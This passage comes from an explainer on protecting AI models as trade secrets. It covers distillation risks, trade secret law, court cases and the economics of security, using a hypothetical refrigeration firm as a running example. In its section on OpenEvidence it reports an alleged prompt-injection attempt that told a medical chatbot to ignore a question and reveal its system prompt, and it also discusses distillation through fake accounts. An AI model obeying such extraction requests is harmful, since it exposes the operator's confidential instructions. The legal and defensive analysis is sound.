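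The contractor also doesn't get the repair records, the training code or the rule about repeated repairs, which the firm can use to make its next version. When the firm fine-tunes a better public model next year, the contractor has to collect new answers. A laboratory that copies a model this way stays behind for the same reason, although MiniMax's quick switch shows that the delay can be short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, observes that many of the most important innovations came from the companies with the most computing power. Distillers benefit from such an innovation only once it reaches a product they can query.

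Distillation still requires a capable base model, chips and skilled staff. Open-weight base models are now available for free, and training a small student model requires few chips or skilled staff. A laboratory trying to match Claude needs thousands of chips, while a contractor training a small student model might need one rented GPU for a weekend.

### Twenty customers the firm knows

The operator of a public chatbot has to accept strangers and can easily miss 25,000 fake accounts among millions of users. The refrigeration firm is in a much better position because it has only about 300 users, of whom about 280 are its own technicians and 20 are outside contractors. It has vetted all the contractors, signed a contract with each and met most of them.

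At 20 questions a day, one contractor would need nearly seven years to collect 50,000 answers. If the firm sets the daily cap at 60, to allow for heatwaves, a contractor who used the full allowance every day would need a little over two years. He would stand out long before then, because nobody repairs 60 freezers a day. If all 20 contractors colluded, they would need only about six weeks, but they compete with each other for work, and the firm would see contractor traffic triple.

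Unlike a public service, the firm can also require a job number with every question and occasionally check that the job exists. This adds a few seconds for honest contractors but forces a distiller to invent thousands of plausible repairs.

Few contractors have a motive to copy the model either. Most want to fix freezers and would have to pay someone to train and maintain a model of their own. The more likely danger is a software company that pays a contractor to use his login. The device and location checks the firm already has for other purposes should catch the clumsier attempts.

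The danger is small, but copying a narrow model takes fewer examples than copying a general one. A contractor who asks 20 genuine questions a day for a year collects 7,300 diagnoses, mainly of the most common faults. That might be enough to teach the public model a good part of what contractors pay for. To find out, the firm can have Dana fine-tune a fresh copy of the public model on 7,300 answers from the firm's model and test it on last year's repairs. If the copy does nearly as well as the firm's model, the firm should lower the cap and give contractors shorter explanations.

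## What trade secret law requires and what it gives in return

Suppose an engineer leaves the refrigeration firm for a competitor, which six months later launches an app that diagnoses freezer faults suspiciously well. Premise 5 is that the law helps when the barriers fail, because a court will recognise the model as the firm's trade secret and order a worthwhile remedy.

American owners mostly sue under two laws with almost identical wording: the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which nearly every state has adopted, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA). The firm would have to argue that:

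1. it has information that is valuable because it is secret;
2. it took reasonable measures to keep that information secret;
3. the competitor got the information by improper means, or from someone it had reason to know had done so;
4. the competitor used the information and harmed the firm.

Under the DTSA, wrongly acquiring or disclosing a secret is enough for liability, even if nobody uses it. But an owner who can't show use will struggle to show much harm. The competitor can also dispute the other three points.

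### Naming the secret

Under section 1839(3) of title 18 of the US Code, a trade secret can be any kind of business, scientific or technical information, including formulas, methods and program code, however it is stored. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep the information secret. The information must also have actual or potential economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and could not readily discover it by proper means.

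The value test is easy to pass. In *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, the law professor John Sprankling quotes an Iowa court's version, under which information passes if it would be useful to a competitor and would take cost, time and effort to duplicate. The secrecy requirement is harder to meet, and the likely dispute over it differs for each asset.

| Asset | Why it may qualify | What the competitor may reply |
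|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nobody can look them up, and they cost money to produce | Most of the firm's 8 billion weights are public, so only its own changes can be secret |
| Training and serving code | Outsiders cannot see it | Much of it is standard open-source software |
| System prompt | Users do not normally see it | The model repeats it to anyone who asks cleverly |
| Algorithmic insight | It saves a competitor months of experiments | It is common knowledge, or part of an engineer's general skill |
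| Repair records | No other company has the collection | The supermarkets have reports on their own freezers |

The owner also has to say precisely what the secret is. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former employees took hardware secrets. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI replied that Apple had not shown that it owned "a protectable trade secret". The refrigeration firm can prepare for this reply by recording the file's fingerprint and the date each time it trains a version of the add-on. These records would later prove which numbers it had and when. The firm also needs a dated written description of the rule about repeated repairs, or it will have only its engineers' word that the rule existed.

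An owner may also have to prove that competitors could not easily have found the secret themselves. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that a federal appeals court ordered a new trial between Comet Technologies and XP Power because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP Power had to prove that someone could lawfully have discovered or reverse-engineered the secrets.

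Secrecy may be the only protection for code and methods that an AI system writes, because American law grants no patent for an invention without a significant human contribution. Sprankling thinks AI systems already produce information that meets the statutory conditions for a trade secret, but he knew of no lawsuit over the theft of an AI-generated secret. Courts have not yet settled who owns such a secret.

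The European Union's 2016 trade secrets directive has a very similar definition. The information must not be generally known to people who normally deal with that kind of information, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to protect it. The directive also lets courts act against goods that significantly benefit from a stolen secret. A model trained with a stolen method might fit that description, though it is unclear whether a model that customers reach only through an API counts as "goods".

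### What counts as reasonable

The DTSA does not define "reasonable measures". *“Reasonable [Cybersecurity] Measures” for Digital Trade Secrets* (Sachdev, 2025), an article in the University of New Hampshire's law review *IDEA*, proposes a framework to help courts and companies decide what counts as reasonable. Before choosing measures, a company would consider three factors: the value of the secret, where and how the company stores it, and who or what may want access to it. Sachdev also cites a standard legal treatise that lists the size and character of a business among the relevant circumstances.

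The refrigeration firm's add-on is valuable to a few competitors but has no value to most other people. It is stored in a rented cloud and in some backups. The people most likely to steal it are rivals, departing engineers and criminals who buy stolen passwords. Given its value, where it is stored and who might steal it, access limits, encrypted storage, confidentiality agreements and the prompt removal of leavers' accounts would probably be reasonable. A laboratory whose weights cost hundreds of millions of dollars and attract foreign intelligence services would find it harder to show that the same measures were reasonable.

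Neither the American statutes nor the directive mentions zero trust, confidential computing or any product. A company can therefore satisfy a court without a vault, and no vendor can promise that its vault will make a model a trade secret.

A company with strong physical security can also lose a trade secret case. Turret Labs, which made software for air cargo, kept its servers in monitored cages in a data centre with restricted access. It let the airline Lufthansa decide who could use the software, and did not allege that Lufthansa or the users had promised to keep what they saw confidential. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of its claim. The alleged secret was what the software did, which users could see, so locking up the servers did not protect it. The refrigeration firm's contractors likewise see diagnoses all day. If the firm wants to call those diagnoses confidential,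 it has to say so in its contract with each contractor.

In January 2026 Rebecca Trinidad lost a case against OpenAI for a similar reason. She said the company had taken "protocols and frameworks" she had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Jon Tigar of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed her claim in his *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, because she had not described any measures to keep her ideas secret and had given them to OpenAI by typing them into ChatGPT. Trinidad argued that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of the output, but the judge replied that she also had to show the information was secret.

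Trinidad's case is a weak test of how courts will treat a serious company, because she represented herself and other courts had dismissed her similar suits as frivolous. But Judge Tigar relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision, under which owners lose their right to a secret if they tell it to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. An engineer who pastes the rule about repeated repairs into a free chatbot takes that risk. A business account whose terms require the vendor to keep prompts confidential is much safer, because the vendor has the duty that OpenAI did not have towards Trinidad.

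The vendor's assurances still need checking. In Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, trade secret litigator Sarah Tishler describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned commercial models to expand plot summaries into full text. The models then reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, presumably because the models had memorised the books in pre-training. Tishler warns that companies may be relying on a false premise if they share secrets because a vendor told them that models don't store data. The experiment used published books, many of which probably appear repeatedly in training data, so it does not show how easily someone could recover a confidential document that appeared there only once.

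### The access log as evidence

A vault's records help the firm in court even if someone steals the model. The table of access rights shows that the firm treated the model as secret, and the log shows who loaded which version, when, and from what device. If an engineer requested permission to copy the weights two days before resigning, the log records that too. Under the DTSA, an owner has three years to sue after it discovers the theft, or should have discovered it with reasonable care, so the firm should keep its logs for at least that long.

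The records can also help the other side. If the firm's policy forbids copies outside the vault, but a backup sits in a folder that all 400 employees can read, the competitor's lawyer will show the judge that folder. Unanswered alerts also look bad. A company is better off with a few rules it follows than with an ambitious policy it ignores. A judge also has less reason to trust a log that an interested party could have edited.

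Apple's complaint shows how useful such evidence can be. In Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, Tishler summarises Apple's account of Chang Liu, an engineer who left for OpenAI. Apple alleges that he kept a company laptop, used an authentication flaw to reach shared network folders after leaving, and downloaded dozens of confidential files. Apple also quotes a message in which he called this access "so funny". If Apple is right, its access controls failed badly, but it could still describe what a particular person did. According to Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*, a judge in October called Apple's concerns about preserving evidence "well-taken" and ordered OpenAI to hand over some documents on an expedited timeline. The court has not decided whether Apple's allegations are true.

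### Improper means, from an aeroplane to a robot

The DTSA lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty of secrecy and espionage as improper means. It excludes reverse engineering, independent development and any other lawful way of acquiring information. An engineer who copies the add-on in breach of his contract clearly uses improper means. Other cases are harder to judge because each step looks lawful.

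In 1969 two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, flew over a methanol plant that the chemical company DuPont was building in Texas. The plant had no roof yet, so photographs from above could reveal a secret process. The Christophers argued that they had broken no law and no promise. In 1970 a federal appeals court ruled against them in *duPont v. Christopher*. It held that DuPont did not have to pay to cover an unfinished plant just to block the view from above. It also held that if an owner has taken reasonable precautions, others may not take the secret to avoid the work of discovering it.

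A model's owner can cite this decision to show that its vault does not have to be impenetrable. It also suggests that a clever way around the vault may be improper even without a break-in. But the court applied Texas law, long before the DTSA was enacted. The DTSA's exception for "other lawful means" gives a defendant a better argument than the Christophers had.

*Compulife v. Newman* (2020) is closer to AI. Anyone could request life insurance quotes on Compulife's public website, and the defendants used a robot to collect more than 43 million of them in four days. The appeals court said the whole collection could be secret even though, as the defendants pointed out, every quote was public. It compared the robot to the aeroplane in the DuPont case. In its view, Compulife had implicitly allowed people to take as many quotes as a human could, and a robot could take far more.

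This reasoning helps owners against large campaigns, such as the one Anthropic attributed to Alibaba. It helps the refrigeration firm much less, because a contractor who saves the answers to his genuine questions collects them at a human pace. The firm needs a contract that forbids him to pass on the diagnoses or train a model on them.

### Asking a chatbot for its instructions

OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, brought the first prominent suits over attempts to extract a system prompt. It sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in February 2025. According to OpenEvidence's complaint, Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie slipped requests for the prompt into medical questions. For example, he allegedly asked about the side effects of the drug Dilantin, then told the model to ignore that question and reveal its instructions.

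OpenEvidence said Mullie had gained access with false medical credentials. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) says that Mullie, a Canadian doctor with no American identification number, entered an invalid one but opened the account in his own name. The dispute concerned one 15-minute chat, in which the model answered in various ways that the question was outside its scope. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had therefore lost nothing. It also noted that OpenEvidence had not shown its prompt to the court, even under seal, and that Anthropic publishes its own system prompts. Pathway said, too, that an OpenEvidence engineer had posed as a doctor to try Pathway's product. JD Supra describes a further defence, that questioning a public chatbot is lawful reverse engineering.

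If Pathway's account is right, OpenEvidence's information stayed secret, so the case is a poor test of what happens when an attack succeeds. Troutman asks whether, in that case, details that a model freely gives out can still be a trade secret. The owner can argue that weak protection does not excuse improper access. The false credentials would help that argument, since the statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means. The opponent can reply that a company has not taken reasonable measures if it puts its secret in every conversation and relies on the model to withhold it. This objection grows stronger as such attacks become better known.

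No court answered the question. Doximity, another medical technology company, bought Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped the first suit in October 2025 to pursue the same allegations in a suit it had filed against Doximity in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). Doximity had also filed countersuits. The two companies settled in October 2026, according to Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*.

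### Distillation against the owner's terms

The law is also unsettled on whether training a model on another model's answers misappropriates a trade secret. Tishler knew of no published decision that directly addressed the question. She sets out the owner's theory that the secret is everything the model has learned, which the owner offered only through controlled access. The distiller replies that it bought a service, studied how it behaved and built a competing product, and that this is reverse engineering.

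OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use complicate the distiller's defence, because both forbid customers to use answers to build competing models. But such a term doesn't necessarily oblige customers to keep the answers secret, and a customer who is free to publish an answer can argue that nothing in it is confidential. The European directive allows people to study a product that is publicly available, or one they lawfully possess if no valid duty limits what they may learn from it. A ban on reverse engineering may therefore count for more when the owner serves only selected customers, as the refrigeration firm does.

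Fake identities make the owner's case much stronger. An honest customer who breaks one clause of a long contract may owe damages for the breach, but someone who opens thousands of accounts under false names has also used misrepresentation. Even then, winning in an American court may achieve little against a company in China. Tishler told the New York Times that much of the conduct happens abroad, where it would be very hard to address.

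American companies have also distilled each other's models. Testifying in his suit against OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. A defendant can also argue that it was only validating its model, because comparing its answers with a rival's requires much the same queries as training on the rival's answers.

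### Proving that a rival used the secret

How hard it is to prove use depends on what the competitor took. If the competitor runs the refrigeration firm's add-on unchanged, an expert with access to the competitor's servers can compare the weights, and a match across millions of them rules out coincidence. The rule about repeated repairs is much harder to trace. It influences which examples go into training, and each example changes many weights slightly, so nobody can recover the rule from the finished model. The expert would have to find it in the competitor's data-cleaning code or messages, and the competitor could still say that its own staff had thought of it.

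The firm can prepare some evidence in advance. For example, it could add ten invented error codes to the repair records, each linked to one of 50 possible faults. No real freezer produces these codes, so they don't mislead technicians. A model trained on other data would have about a 1 in 50 chance of matching each invented pairing, and less than a one in a million chance of matching five or more of the ten. If the competitor's app matches that many, it almost certainly learned from the firm's records or from a model trained on them.

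A large laboratory's training methods leave fewer traces that an outsider can test. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* considers how xAI could have proved that OpenAI used its secrets. The case never got that far because Judge Rita Lin dismissed it twice.

The court first dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. xAI alleged that several employees had left around the same time, talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on the encrypted messaging app Signal, and downloaded xAI's material while negotiating job offers. According to Mondaq, xAI did not allege that OpenAI had received the material or built it into its systems. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," Lin wrote, as quoted in *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (Brittain, 2026).

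xAI then narrowed its case to a recruitment presentation by Xuechen Li, the engineer it accuses of copying its files. It said Li had disclosed techniques for training Grok 4, and that one slide bore the word "confidential". Lin dismissed this version on 15 June and did not allow another. She found that OpenAI's staff might have had innocent reasons not to recognise a trade secret. They could have thought, for example, that "confidential" referred to Li's promise to keep the recruitment process private. She also held that passively receiving a secret is not enough for liability, because a company acquires a secret only by actively seeking it. As Bloomberg summarises the ruling, asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft.

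The evidence that a competitor used a trade secret is on the competitor's computers, and a court normally orders the competitor to produce it only after the owner has made a plausible case. xAI asked for a six-month pause to look for evidence, and the court refused because a plaintiff has to investigate before suing. The rule protects companies from competitors who sue just to see their code. OpenEvidence, for instance, had demanded access to Pathway's source code after that one 15-minute chat.

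xAI's access logs could support its separate claims against Li, but they end where his files left the company. Tishler writes in Beck Reed Riden's account of the case that a successful criminal prosecution of Li would give xAI a government-backed record of the theft. xAI would still have to show what OpenAI knew.

### What a court can order

An owner who wins under the DTSA can get an order against further use or disclosure, and money for its losses and the other side's unjust gains. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the court may award up to twice that amount in additional damages and order the other side to pay the owner's legal fees. In extraordinary circumstances, the court can have officers seize property before the other side learns of the case.

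None of this restores the secrecy of a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded. But Sprankling cites a Californian decision that posting a secret online does not end its protection if the posting is obscure or short-lived enough that competitors don't learn of it. So if someone uploads the refrigeration firm's add-on to a public site, the firm should demand its removal within hours.

Suing is expensive, and a trade secret owner may have to pay the defendant's legal fees as well. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay $1,041,859.90 in fees, arguing that xAI had brought its claim in bad faith. OpenAI said the figure left out the fees of some of its lawyers and all its work before the suit. The case never reached trial, but that sum could easily exceed everything the refrigeration firm has spent on its model.

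In a criminal case, the government pays for the prosecution instead of the trade secret's owner. The judge upheld Linwei Ding's convictions for trade secret theft, each carrying a maximum of ten years, but threw out the espionage counts, which also require that the defendant intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Ding was sentenced to just under a year, more than four years after he first uploaded Google's files. The conviction may deter other engineers, but Google can't count on it to undo any benefit that competitors got from the files.

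### What competitors may freely do

Trade secret law protects a company against theft, but not against competitors who discover the secret lawfully. If the refrigeration firm's competitor collects its own repair records and discovers the same rule, it may use the rule. It may also buy a product, take it apart and learn from it. Sprankling describes someone who lawfully discovers a secret in either way as functionally a co-owner. A patent holder, by contrast, can stop even an independent inventor, but only for about 20 years and only after publishing the invention.

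AI may make independent development harder to define. Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, expect courts to reconsider what counts as independent when a programmer describes a product in ordinary language and an AI system writes the code. The programmer may not know where the design came from.

An engineer may also take general skills to a new job. Tishler cites a 2020 California case that Apple won as the defendant. The court held that hiring someone who remembers a former employer's information is not misappropriation by itself. California law also voids agreements not to join a competitor. Under the DTSA, a court may not forbid someone to take a job, and any conditions it sets must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows.

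The rule about repeated repairs is near this boundary. A court might well call it a secret if the firm wrote it down, limited who knew it and told its engineers that it was confidential. But a court is unlikely to stop an engineer from using the broader lesson that noisy records make bad training data, because that lesson has become part of her general skill.

### Secrets that an AI system could find

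Sprankling argues that AI will end some trade secrets without anyone stealing them. Information loses protection when others can readily find it. Courts judge this by the time, effort and expense a search would take, and they have assumed that a human does the searching. In one case, a court protected a list of fireworks customers partly because the owner had spent hundreds of hours telephoning strangers to compile it. If an AI system can compile such a list in minutes, Sprankling thinks the list may no longer qualify. An owner who created information with AI would face the same problem, and might have to show that no public system could produce it from a similar prompt.

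His argument applies mainly to information that someone can assemble from public sources. No AI system, however capable, can find 15 years of unpublished repair records on the internet or deduce the exact weights produced by training on them. Sprankling also notes that an owner would be helped if competitors couldn't use the system that produced the information, or if that system had needed an unusually long and detailed prompt. He leaves open whether using AI to uncover an existing secret might count as improper means.

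Algorithmic insights are more exposed. If a competitor asks a capable model for 20 ways to clean repair data, one of them may be to leave out repairs that a second technician had to redo. Testing all 20 would cost $10,000 at $500 per fine-tuning run, and an AI agent could do much of the work. The firm could still claim the knowledge of which method works best as a trade secret, but a competitor could reproduce it cheaply, and a court might decide that it was readily ascertainable.

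### Disclosures that a vault cannot prevent

The DTSA also protects people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, or for disclosing one in a document filed with a court under seal. An engineer who thinks her employer is hiding an illegal practice may therefore describe it to the authorities in confidence, whatever her confidentiality agreement says.

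The immunity doesn't cover publishing a secret or breaking into a system to get documents. A company may limit what its employees can open, but it can't punish them under trade secret law for a protected report about what they have seen. To claim extra damages or legal fees from an employee who later steals a secret, the company must mention the immunity in its confidentiality agreements or refer there to a policy that does. The European directive goes further and protects people who reveal wrongdoing to serve the general public interest. Sprankling proposes a narrow right to disclose AI secrets when human health and safety require it.

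Regulators can demand access too. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, but the developer then depends on their security as well as its own. The developer's access policy should include a supervised way for inspectors to examine the model, so that staff don't resort to emailing files.

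California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish documentation about their training data. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that xAI challenged the law and a court refused to suspend it. The challenge then went to a federal appeals court, where California defended the law as serving an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

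The law requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, even if they only fine-tune someone else's model. If the refrigeration firm offered its app to the public in California, it would have to publish such a summary. It could say that it trained the model on its own repair reports, and roughly how many, without publishing any of them.

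## How far secrecy preserves a model's value

The refrigeration firm could keep its model secret for years and still lose the income from it, because contractors will stop paying once a free model diagnoses freezers just as well. Premise 6 is that the secret stays valuable long enough to repay the cost of protecting it.

### Secret, exclusive or valuable

A model is secret if outsiders have neither its weights nor the know-how behind it. It is exclusive if no competitor can offer an equally good one. It is valuable if the owner earns or saves more with it than without it. A model can lose any one of these properties and keep the other two. A vault directly protects only secrecy.

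| What happens | Secret | Exclusive | Valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A competitor trains an equally good model on its own repair records | Yes | No | Yes, because it still saves the firm's technicians time |
| Supermarkets switch to freezers that report their own faults | Yes | Yes | No |
| The firm patents its diagnostic method, which means publishing it | No | Yes | Yes |

Competitors often catch up without a leak. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less computing power for training. Even if a model stays in a vault, releasing the product shows competitors that it can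 be built, so they can put their effort into it with much less risk of failure.

### How quickly others catch up

Open-weight models give a rough measure of how long a lead lasts, because once one matches a closed model, anyone can download something equally good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matched each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that had scored as high. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, when the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagships ranged from 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) to 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind at release.

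Epoch AI's own index gives similar results. *Open-weight models* put the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and an estimate published in May 2026 put it at four months for the period since January 2026.

Other tests show a longer lag. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model for a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how a model handles a customer's own work. Barry puts the lag in cyberattack and defence skills at six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI, the British government's AI Security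 Institute, estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier models.

Researchers disagree about whether leads are getting shorter. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and concludes that the catch-up time halves with each. Open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, and 4.8 and 6 months to match two closed models from the start of the current era of AI agents. The drop is clear but less than a halving, and three eras are too few to establish a trend. Epoch AI's averages, three months and then four, do not show leads getting shorter.

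A lead over other closed models can be shorter still. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic released models every 51 days on average in the current era. The lead also makes no difference to many customers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that the best closed models can handle tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, but that an open-weight model is also good enough for shorter tasks.

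All these leads shrank even though the leading laboratories guarded their weights. Cloutier and colleagues write that "nothing stays secret forever" and count distillation among the reasons. Better secrecy might have made the leads last longer, but nobody has measured by how much. Epoch AI thinks computing power matters most, and doubts that copied methods and distillation together can make up for having a tenth of a competitor's chips. If Epoch AI is right, a laboratory with far more chips would keep part of its lead even after a theft.

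### The same quality for less money

Competition can push down a model's price even before anyone builds a better one. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Among the models that offered the best performance for their price, the cost of achieving a given score fell to between a tenth and a fifth of its earlier level within a year. At that rate, a company that charges $100 for a batch of work today should expect someone to offer the same quality for $10 to $20 a year from now.

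Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms alone cut prices roughly threefold per year. They looked only at open-weight models, whose prices should be close to cost because many companies can host them, and then removed the effect of cheaper chips. Epoch AI's earlier estimates of the total price decline were much higher, ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues got lower figures partly because they counted how many tokens a model needs for a whole test, and newer models need more.

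Prices fall fastest for the highest levels of ability. On difficult science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the best-scoring group of models and only 1.7-fold for the weakest. But the cost of running the best models available at any time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because these models were larger and did more reasoning. Customers who want the best model keep paying more, but keeping last year's best model secret does little to stop its price from falling.

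### The shelf life of an insight

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" to mean how long an algorithmic insight continues to give its owner an advantage. It ends when a better technique replaces the insight or someone else discovers it independently, whichever comes first. If a training method would stay useful for three years but a competitor works it out in five months, its shelf life is five months. Some insights last only weeks and others may last years.

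A secret method that halves the computing power a laboratory needs gives it a lead of about eight months, because at the historical rate of algorithmic progress the whole field takes about that long to achieve the same saving. That rate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for each halving. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a newer estimate of sixfold progress a year, at which a halving takes about 4.6 months (12 × log 2 ÷ log 6).

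Most insights are worth much less than a halving. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that progress comes in rare jumps. At the computing scale of 2023, the switch from an older network design to the transformer accounted for 72 per cent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest came from better balancing model size against the amount of training data. A laboratory therefore has a few ideas that deserve years of protection and many that don't, though it may not know at first which are which. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, so nobody knows how long it would have stayed secret.

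### What a theft costs, month by month

In a hypothetical example, a company releases one new model a year. The model's lead initially brings in $10 million a month in extra profit, which falls at a constant rate to zero over eight months as competitors catch up. The total is half of 8 × $10 million, or $40 million.

If a theft ends the advantage at once after t months, the company loses whatever profit was still to come:

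loss = $40 million × (1 − t/8)²

A theft on the first day costs the company all $40 million. A theft at month four, halfway through the period, costs $10 million, because the company has already earned three quarters of the profit. At month six, the loss is $2.5 million. If the theft is equally likely at any time in the eight months, the average loss is a third of the total, or $13.3 million.

Suppose the full vault costs $3 million a year, and its approvals and restrictions delay the release by half a month. Competitors don't wait, so the company loses the most profitable half-month of its lead, which is worth $4.8 million. Protection pays if

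reduction in the chance of theft × $13.3 million > $3 million + $4.8 million

To pay for itself, the vault would have to lower the chance of theft that year by 59 percentage points, for example from 65 per cent to 6. Few companies face a risk close to that high. If the vault caused no delay, a reduction of 23 points would be enough. Basic measures that cost $300,000 and cause no delay would need to lower the chance by only a little over 2 points.

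In this example, slower work costs more than the vault. A one-month delay would cost $9.4 million, almost as much as the theft at month four, and the company would lose that money every year even if nobody stole the model.

The result is very different if the lead lasts four years, with the extra profit falling from $10 million a month to zero over that time. The extra profit then totals $240 million, and the average theft costs $80 million. Four years of the vault and one half-month delay cost about $17 million, so the vault pays for itself if it lowers the chance of theft over that period by at least 21 percentage points. Heavy protection makes sense when the lead is long or very profitable, capable thieves want the model, and the company can protect it without slowing its engineers much.

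The formula omits some benefits of protection. A thief who also gets the training methods can use them to compete with the company's next model, and the company's profit does not include harm to other people, such as attacks carried out with a stolen model. But the formula also overstates some losses, because a thief without chips, staff or customers cannot immediately end the company's advantage.

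A model can lose its lead quickly even if nobody steals it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken OpenAI's GPT-5 within three months. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit from all its products during the four months in 2025 when GPT-5 was its flagship. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. Some of that research will also benefit later models, so the loss on GPT-5 doesn't mean the research was a bad investment.

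The same figures support spending heavily on security. Gross profit was about $500 million a month. If only a tenth of that depended on having a better model than competitors, each month of the lead was worth $50 million.

### A model that few people may use

Restricting a model to a few users makes it safer but limits what it can earn. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* lists closed developers' usual sources of income as fees per token, subscriptions, and charges for customising a model. Income from each grows with the number of customers. A million subscribers at $20 a month bring in $240 million a year. To earn the same from 20 vetted companies, the owner would have to charge each $12 million a year.

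The owner also learns less when fewer people use the model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead of open-weight developers by training directly on user feedback. A laboratory that keeps its best model in a vault gives up most of that feedback.

Internal use can still justify a closed model. If the refrigeration firm's model saves each of its 280 technicians 20 minutes a day, at $50 an hour and 250 working days a year, it is worth nearly $1.2 million a year. If the 20 contractors pay $100 a month each, they bring in $24,000 a year. By shutting them out, the firm could avoid most of the risk that someone copies the model through its answers, and would lose only about 2 per cent of the model's value.

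A leading laboratory has a harder choice because its outside income is much larger. It can use its best model to speed up its own research, and Epoch AI notes that keeping such a model for itself or for selected customers would make distillation difficult. But the laboratory then has to pay for its chips with income from weaker models, whose prices are falling.

### Other ways to protect the income

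A patent can be enforced even against someone who develops the same invention independently, but patent offices often take two years or more to grant one, and by then most AI models have lost their lead. A patent on a training method is also hard to enforce, because competitors use such methods inside their own data centres, where the patent holder can't easily detect them. Patents suit inventions that stay competitive for longer, such as a new sensor for freezers.

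Copyright costs nothing and protects source code and manuals against copying, but it doesn't cover the method the code carries out, so a competitor may write its own version. Whether copyright covers weights is unsettled, since software produces them without a human choosing each number.

Contracts can restrict how customers use a model's answers, even when those answers are not secret. Gershenson and Pope warn that an owner's claims may fail if its terms don't clearly limit use, disclosure, retention and the training of other models. A contract binds only those who agree to it. A two-year subscription also keeps bringing in money if competitors catch up before it ends.

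**Customer loyalty** can last longer than a technical lead. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. Closed models had about 80 per cent of the usage and over 95 per cent of the revenue, and on average cost six times as much as open-weight models. Some customers paid more for a closed model that scored worse. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, brand loyalty and trust as reasons, but could not separate their effects. The study covered May to September 2025 (Eastwood, *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*), and open-weight models have since gained a much larger share on OpenRouter, so loyalty may not hold customers for long. A better product also helps to keep them. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for their daily work even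 though Kimi K3 might score higher on their tests, partly because of the software Anthropic had built around its models.

The refrigeration firm's private data is its best protection. Suppose its model diagnoses 85 per cent of last year's faults correctly, and the public model it started from manages 60 per cent. If next year's public model reaches 80 per cent without fine-tuning, the firm's old weights will have lost most of their value. But the firm can then fine-tune the new model on its private repair records and perhaps reach 90 per cent. The firm should repeat this test whenever a good open-weight model appears, because the gap between its own model's score and the public model's measures how much advantage its weights still have to protect.

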